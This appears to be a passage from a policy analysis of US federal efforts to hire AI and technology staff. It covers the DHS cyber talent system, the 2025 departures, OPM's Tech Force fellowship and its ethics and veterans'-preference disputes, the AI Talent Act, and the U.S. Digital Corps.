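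Hiring through the DHS cyber talent management system was slow from the start. Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) reported that the department hoped to make 150 offers in the first fiscal year and made 21 hires. By May 2024 it had received nearly 25,000 applications, made over 345 initial offers and onboarded 189 people. The inspector general later found that the system had produced only several hundred hires, against an estimate of 2,000, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

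Pay explains only part of the shortfall. Hysen told Congress that the department had taken too long to launch the system and that security vetting sometimes determined how quickly new hires could start. The first hire took six months. The inspector general's review of cyber, technology and AI hiring across DHS cited pay gaps with the private sector, but also complex clearance requirements and inconsistent practices among the department's agencies.

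The system is also a weak test of whether high salaries attract senior engineers, because over half of its employees in 2024 were at entry or developmental level, where the high salary ceiling would have made little difference. It is better evidence of how long a new personnel system takes to build, which matters to anyone who proposes one for AI.

Hysen reported a two-year retention rate of 94 percent, compared with an average of 80 percent in the technology industry. But the department had made only 21 hires by the end of September 2022, so at most about that many people could have completed two years when he testified. Hysen also wanted more data. He did not tell Congress what the system had cost, so it is hard to judge whether 189 employees justified the expense.

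The department has kept the system and is widening its use. In November 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to use it to hire technology staff faster, according to Nextgov's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). By August 2026 DHS listed CISA, ICE, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and two headquarters offices as hiring through it.

### The departures of 2025

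When President Trump took office in January 2025, the surge's earliest recruits had been in government for little more than a year. Many were still on probation or had fixed-term appointments, which made them easier to dismiss than established permanent staff. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and in February the administration told agencies to lay off probationary employees.

Most of the surge hires were soon gone, according to several former officials cited in TIME (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). Those officials said the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, fired hundreds of recent technology hires as part of wider dismissals. DOGE also absorbed the U.S. Digital Service, and Musk eliminated 18F, which had helped create the IRS's free filing program.

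The best-known figure for the losses is an estimate by Angelica Quirarte, who helped hire about 250 AI experts under Biden. She told Bennett that about 10 percent of them, or roughly 25 people, were still in the federal government in April 2025. Quirarte knew the group well, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so she could not have seen most of the later departures from the inside. A year later, Brookings still found it unclear how much of the new AI talent the government had lost.

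The firmer numbers cover much larger groups, in which AI staff were a small minority:

- DHS cut 405 employees in February 2025, most of them at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to Barr (2025), in *DHS cuts at least 405 employees from workforce*.
- Probationary employees across the government left at a higher rate in 2025 than the workforce as a whole. Bogardus (2026), in *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit*, took this finding from a GAO analysis.
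- More than 387,000 employees had left through firings, layoffs and buyouts by March 2026, while the government hired about 123,000, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Some figures from early 2025 refer to plans. For example, Lawfare described a proposal to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI). The fate of the DHS AI Corps is also uncertain. According to a March 2026 update to a company blog post, *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires* (Werner, 2024), the corps grew to more than 30 technologists before the department effectively disbanded it as a central unit. The update cites unnamed reports.

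The administration defended the cuts as efficient. White House spokesman Davis Ingle told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Trump had a mandate to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse and had made the government more efficient. OPM had told agencies to fire probationary employees who did not meet high standards, according to Fortune (2025), while Musk spoke of deleting entire agencies so they could not grow back. Everett Kelley, president of the largest federal employees' union, replied that the administration was choosing whom to fire based on when they were hired, regardless of performance. Efficiency is a weak explanation for losing AI staff, since in April 2025 the administration's own budget office told agencies to recruit people with experience building and running AI systems.

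The former officials whom Bennett interviewed expected agencies to rely more on costlier outside companies. Contractors already did much of the work. Brookings found that, among 2025 federal AI projects with available development details, contractors were involved in about 63 percent overall and 72 percent of those in full deployment. Most projects lacked such details, and the figures do not show how much the departures increased agencies' reliance on contractors.

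Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, compared with 318 listings in 2024 alone. By June 2026, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, was promoting special recruiting programs for technologists and job postings shared by several agencies. Newhouse (2026) pointed out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration had used both.

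## The Tech Force and the hiring bills of 2025–2026

The largest recruiting program that Kupor was promoting is the U.S. Tech Force, which OPM announced on December 15, 2025. It aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, most of them early in their careers. LawAI points out that this is about four times as many as the Biden administration's surge hired in its first year. OPM said the recruits would work in teams on the government's most complex technical problems, in departments including the Treasury and Veterans Affairs.

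### How the program works

OPM finds and tests the applicants, and agencies hire and pay them. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), which sets the rules for one participating department, describes three steps. Applicants take a standard technical test from an outside vendor, reviewers check their résumés for relevant experience, and interviewers pass or fail them. Those who pass all three steps go on a shared certificate. Human resources staff therefore no longer have to judge engineering work they are not qualified to assess.

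Agencies appoint the fellows under a part of Schedule A meant for fellowships. An appointment lasts up to two years, which the agency can extend to four, and gives the fellow no right to another federal job afterward. OPM can also let agencies exclude fellows from their staffing ceilings, which removes one obstacle that officials described to GAO in 2021. Agencies still have to pay for salaries and projects from their existing budgets. LawAI warned that this could delay hiring and suggested that Congress fund the program directly.

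Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) gave the salary range as $150,000 to $200,000, which tops out slightly above the General Schedule cap. Fellows earn this much because they generally enter at GS-14, a grade usually held by experienced staff. The first fellow to start work had graduated from college the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). A person familiar with the program told the publication that the candidates lacked the usual experience for the grade, and that nobody yet knew how their pay would affect their teams' morale.

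The Tech Force has raised pay for beginners without any new law. It does much less for a senior machine-learning engineer, whose pay is still subject to the same cap and might be little more than a recent graduate's.

About 40 companies had joined as partners by May 2026, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. They offer training, nominate employees and lend engineering managers to lead the younger fellows. Nominees apply through USAJOBS announcements that do not appear in public searches. OPM wanted more than 100 managers, but only about 15 were in the hiring process in late May, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

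Some agencies have their own versions of the Tech Force. NASA Force began in March 2026. The Defense Department's version, War Force, operates under the Tech Force, according to *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026). In November, Kupor said he planned more hiring drives for particular departments.

### From 35,000 inquiries to 500 engineers

About 35,000 people told OPM they might want to join the Tech Force, and just under 10,000 applied, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*. By mid-April, OPM was offering agencies more than 700 candidates who had passed its assessments.

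Kupor had hoped for 1,000 hires by the end of March. In late May the program's director, Kevin Hennecken, said that agencies had hired about 200 people, about 10 of whom had started work. He expected more than 100 to be at work in June and 300 to 500 by the end of the summer. FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* reported that, at a conference in June, he said about 60 were at work.

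On November 17 Kupor said that "just about 500 engineers" were working in agencies and that the program was going really well. Alder (2026), in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, noted that this was half the goal for the first cohort. An OPM spokesperson told her that hiring was continuing and that the program would reach its goal.

Five hundred people in under a year is still a good result compared with earlier efforts. It is twice the surge's first-year total, which included lawyers and recruiters, whereas all 500 had passed a technical assessment.

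### Why the start was slow

Schedule A lets an agency skip steps that come before a job offer. In spring 2026 much of the delay came after the offer, so 200 people had jobs but only 10 were at work. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had only just reached background checks in late May, after overhauling its hiring process. Its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, said he would hire 50 to 100 fellows if he could. He said agency personnel offices were juggling the program with other priorities, and he did not blame OPM.

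Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, similarly complained that even if Hennecken brought her 300 people, her human resources office might take a month to onboard them.

Agencies were also unsure of the rules. They normally have to give priority to laid-off federal employees who apply for other government jobs. Kupor said the Tech Force's hiring authority does not require this and that OPM had to explain the difference to human resources staff. The Commerce Department did not issue its own rules for the program until March 30, one day before Kupor's original target date.

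Choosing candidates also took time. Agencies were not used to hiring from a central list, and according to FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, managers who do not trust someone else's assessment often screen the candidates again, sometimes twice. This creates more work than if each agency had recruited separately. FAS recommends having respected specialists help design the assessment from the start.

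On June 2, in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies to hire from the existing lists before advertising similar jobs. He asked them to put a senior official in charge of each priority occupation and to resolve whatever was delaying selections, such as unconfirmed funding, unavailable interviewers or unstarted security checks. Most of these delays are management problems that a new hiring authority would not solve.

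### The dispute over veterans' preference

Pete Waterman runs FedRAMP, the government's program for checking the security of cloud services. In July 2026 he complained on LinkedIn that veterans' preference was keeping qualified technologists off his team. He wrote that even the Tech Force had refused to let his team consider "normal folks" until every veteran had received an offer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026). He said FedRAMP could not do its job without people who had worked on cloud services in the private sector.

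The General Services Administration put Waterman on leave. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said Waterman had denigrated veterans' preference, and that veterans made up about 30 percent of the agency's staff. A Treasury recruiter who replied to the post thought better training for human resources staff would do more good than criticizing veterans or the laws that protect them. MeriTalk reported that Waterman was due back at work on August 27.

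The veterans on a Tech Force certificate have passed the same tests and interviews as everyone else on it. Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, who once worked on hiring reform at the White House budget office, described testing first as an improvement on the older practice of applying preference before assessing applicants' skills. This does not fully answer Waterman's objection, since a candidate can pass a general software test without having worked on cloud security. Testing for the specific skills such jobs require would help him more than abolishing the preference.

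The preference affects who receives an offer, so it cannot explain why people waited so long to start, though it may have slowed the offers. Mattingley thought the loss of human resources staff in the 2025 cuts was probably slowing federal hiring further, and that changing the law would achieve little if the remaining staff could not apply the new law well.

### A warning from an earlier fellowship

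The Presidential Management Fellows program recruited people with many kinds of training, and it worked much as the Tech Force does. OPM assessed the applicants and named finalists, and agencies decided whether to hire them. Over the ten years before the program ended in 2025, an average of half the finalists did not get a federal job, according to LawAI. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have discouraged some agencies, and finalists may have taken other jobs because hiring was slow.

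The Tech Force may have a similar placement rate. Kupor's June memo listed 911 candidates as available. If the list had not grown since then, the 500 people at work in November would be about half of it. OPM has kept recruiting, so the true share is probably lower, although some candidates may still be waiting to start.

LawAI suggested that OPM match candidates with agencies, as new American doctors are matched with hospitals, so that agencies would not compete for the same few people. NSCAI had planned something similar for graduates of its academy.

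### Managers who keep their company stock

The most serious criticism of the Tech Force concerns the managers on leave from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. Technology companies pay many employees partly in stock that becomes theirs in installments if they stay. A criminal law forbids federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work, so OPM asked the Justice Department whether the managers could keep receiving this stock.

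The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concluded that people who join the government can generally keep receiving stock that a company awarded them earlier. The law applies only if there is "an intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government service. A company is paying for past work if it awarded the stock before the employee had any plan to join the government and it treats government service like other kinds of leave. Kupor's *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) argued that nearly everyone the government wants from the private sector has such stock, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable."

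He is probably right about recruitment, but the critics worry more about a second law, which bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. OPM told the Justice Department to assume that managers would stay out of anything affecting their employer. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in the George W. Bush White House, said this was "where the danger is." He said someone who advised the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his time.

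OPM responds that the recruits will work on discrete projects at GS-14 and will not make policy. That is reassuring about a manager who repairs a benefits database, but less reassuring about one who helps an agency choose AI tools, because a decision about a competitor's product can affect the manager's own company. The Commerce Department requires a detailed analysis of each nominee's duties before appointment, which is a sensible safeguard if its ethics lawyers have time to do it properly.

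The opinion may also be a poor fit for the managers, even though an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that it would probably apply mainly to them. The Justice Department based its analysis on OPM's description of the typical recruit as young and inexperienced, with a standard pay package. It did not consider the more complicated packages that top executives receive, or stock in start-ups.

### Hiring after the departures

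Critics also asked why the government was recruiting technologists so soon after pushing so many out. Nearly 20,000 technology employees left in 2025, or about 40 for every Tech Force fellow at work in November. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, welcomed the idea of recruiting technologists but told Defense One that DOGE had driven out talented people already in government. He feared that the newcomers, like some of DOGE's early staff, might not understand or respect the legal limits on government work.

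The program has no "political mission," according to its website. On the departures, Kupor replied that the government still has too few people with technical skills and needs to start recruiting them again. The shortage is a good reason to hire, but it does not explain why laid-off technologists should get no priority.

The 549 CyberCorps scholars listed in the June memo were also available to OPM. The government had already paid for their degrees, and agencies could hire them without a competition at entry-level grades. They may not have suited every Tech Force job, but an agency that needed junior cybersecurity staff could have hired them for much less than a GS-14 salary.

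### How much of the work is AI

The Tech Force's published numbers do not show how many fellows work on AI. The 911 candidates on the June list were 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts, with no separate category for AI. A software engineer who builds an AI tool for an agency would be counted the same as one who replaces a payroll system.

It is also unclear whether any fellow tests frontier models at CAISI. The center is part of the Commerce Department, whose Tech Force rules cover the development and use of AI systems and "governance frameworks," so the department could probably assign fellows there. But neither those rules nor the program's list of typical projects mentions model evaluation. LawAI argued that OPM should add it, partly because unusual national security work might attract better applicants.

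The program does not seem well designed for this work. Most fellows are too early in their careers to have the knowledge that evaluators need. The managers from AI companies might have that knowledge, but one who owns OpenAI stock would have a conflict of interest in testing models from OpenAI or its competitors.

### The AI Talent Act

Five days before OPM announced the Tech Force, a group from both parties led by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Talent Act, with Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted leading it in the Senate. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Jacobs, Obernolte, Fallon, Brown and Sens. Kim, Husted Lead Bipartisan* (2025) lists its main provisions:

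- Agencies would set up talent teams to improve how they recruit and assess technical staff, and OPM could create a central team to run pooled hiring and train the others.
- Specialists in a field could write and run the skills tests for jobs in it, and agencies could reuse those tests through a shared online platform.
- Agencies could share lists of qualified candidates.
- Automated self-assessments would end over five years, with limited waivers that agencies would have to post publicly.

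Jacobs argued that private companies can hire faster and pay more than the government. None of these provisions deals with pay, and most concern things agencies can already do. The Tech Force uses shared lists and outside tests, and the 2025 Merit Hiring Plan already restricts self-ratings. The bill's main value would be to make these practices harder for a later administration to drop.

The talent teams and the role for specialists are the most useful parts because they address the shortage of skilled recruiters, which held back the surge, and the distrust of shared lists, which FAS describes. But the teams would cost money, and agencies already pay for their Tech Force fellows from existing budgets.

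In June 2026, wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI Talent Act* (2025), showed no action on the House bill since its referral to the House oversight committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Staying after two years

LawAI doubted that two-year terms would change the federal workforce for long. Kupor thinks young people don't expect to spend 30 or 40 years with one employer, and more of them will try government if they can leave easily. He expects many fellows to move to the private sector, where partner companies have promised to consider them for jobs.

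The U.S. Digital Corps uses a different model, with two-year fellowships meant to lead to permanent jobs. Fellows start at GS-9, with a salary of $86,000 in Washington, far less than the Tech Force pays. GSA (2024) reported more than 2,000 applications for a class of 70, so the lower pay did not leave the program short of applicants.

In July 2026 the Digital Corps graduated 71 fellows, its largest class so far. The program's director, Kuang (2026), wrote in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87 percent, or about 62, were continuing in full-time government roles. MeriTalk reported that 95 percent of the first class, which graduated in 2024, planned to stay. Both figures describe fellows at graduation, so they don't measure how many will still be in government several years later. The fellows had also chosen a program that promised a federal career, so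 they might have stayed at a high rate under other terms.

Still, the results make it hard to argue that young technologists will come only for a short, well-paid term. Some of their work also reduced the government's dependence on contractors. Two fellows led the first transfer of critical patient safety data in the organ transplant system from contractors' computers to the government's own. Kupor praised the Digital Corps' graduates at their ceremony, but Nextgov/FCW reported in May that the program had not taken in a new class since Trump returned to office. In August, OPM set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least a third of all outside hires, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026).

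A House bill from November 2026 would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). This would bring the Tech Force closer to the Digital Corps model. The bill's sponsor, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, wants to "open the door" to longer service.

The president could grant fellows non-competitive eligibility by executive order, as LawAI proposed, without waiting for Congress. The eligibility could last three years so that fellows could work elsewhere and then return. The first two-year terms will not end until spring 2028. A statute would be more durable, because the next president could revoke an order.
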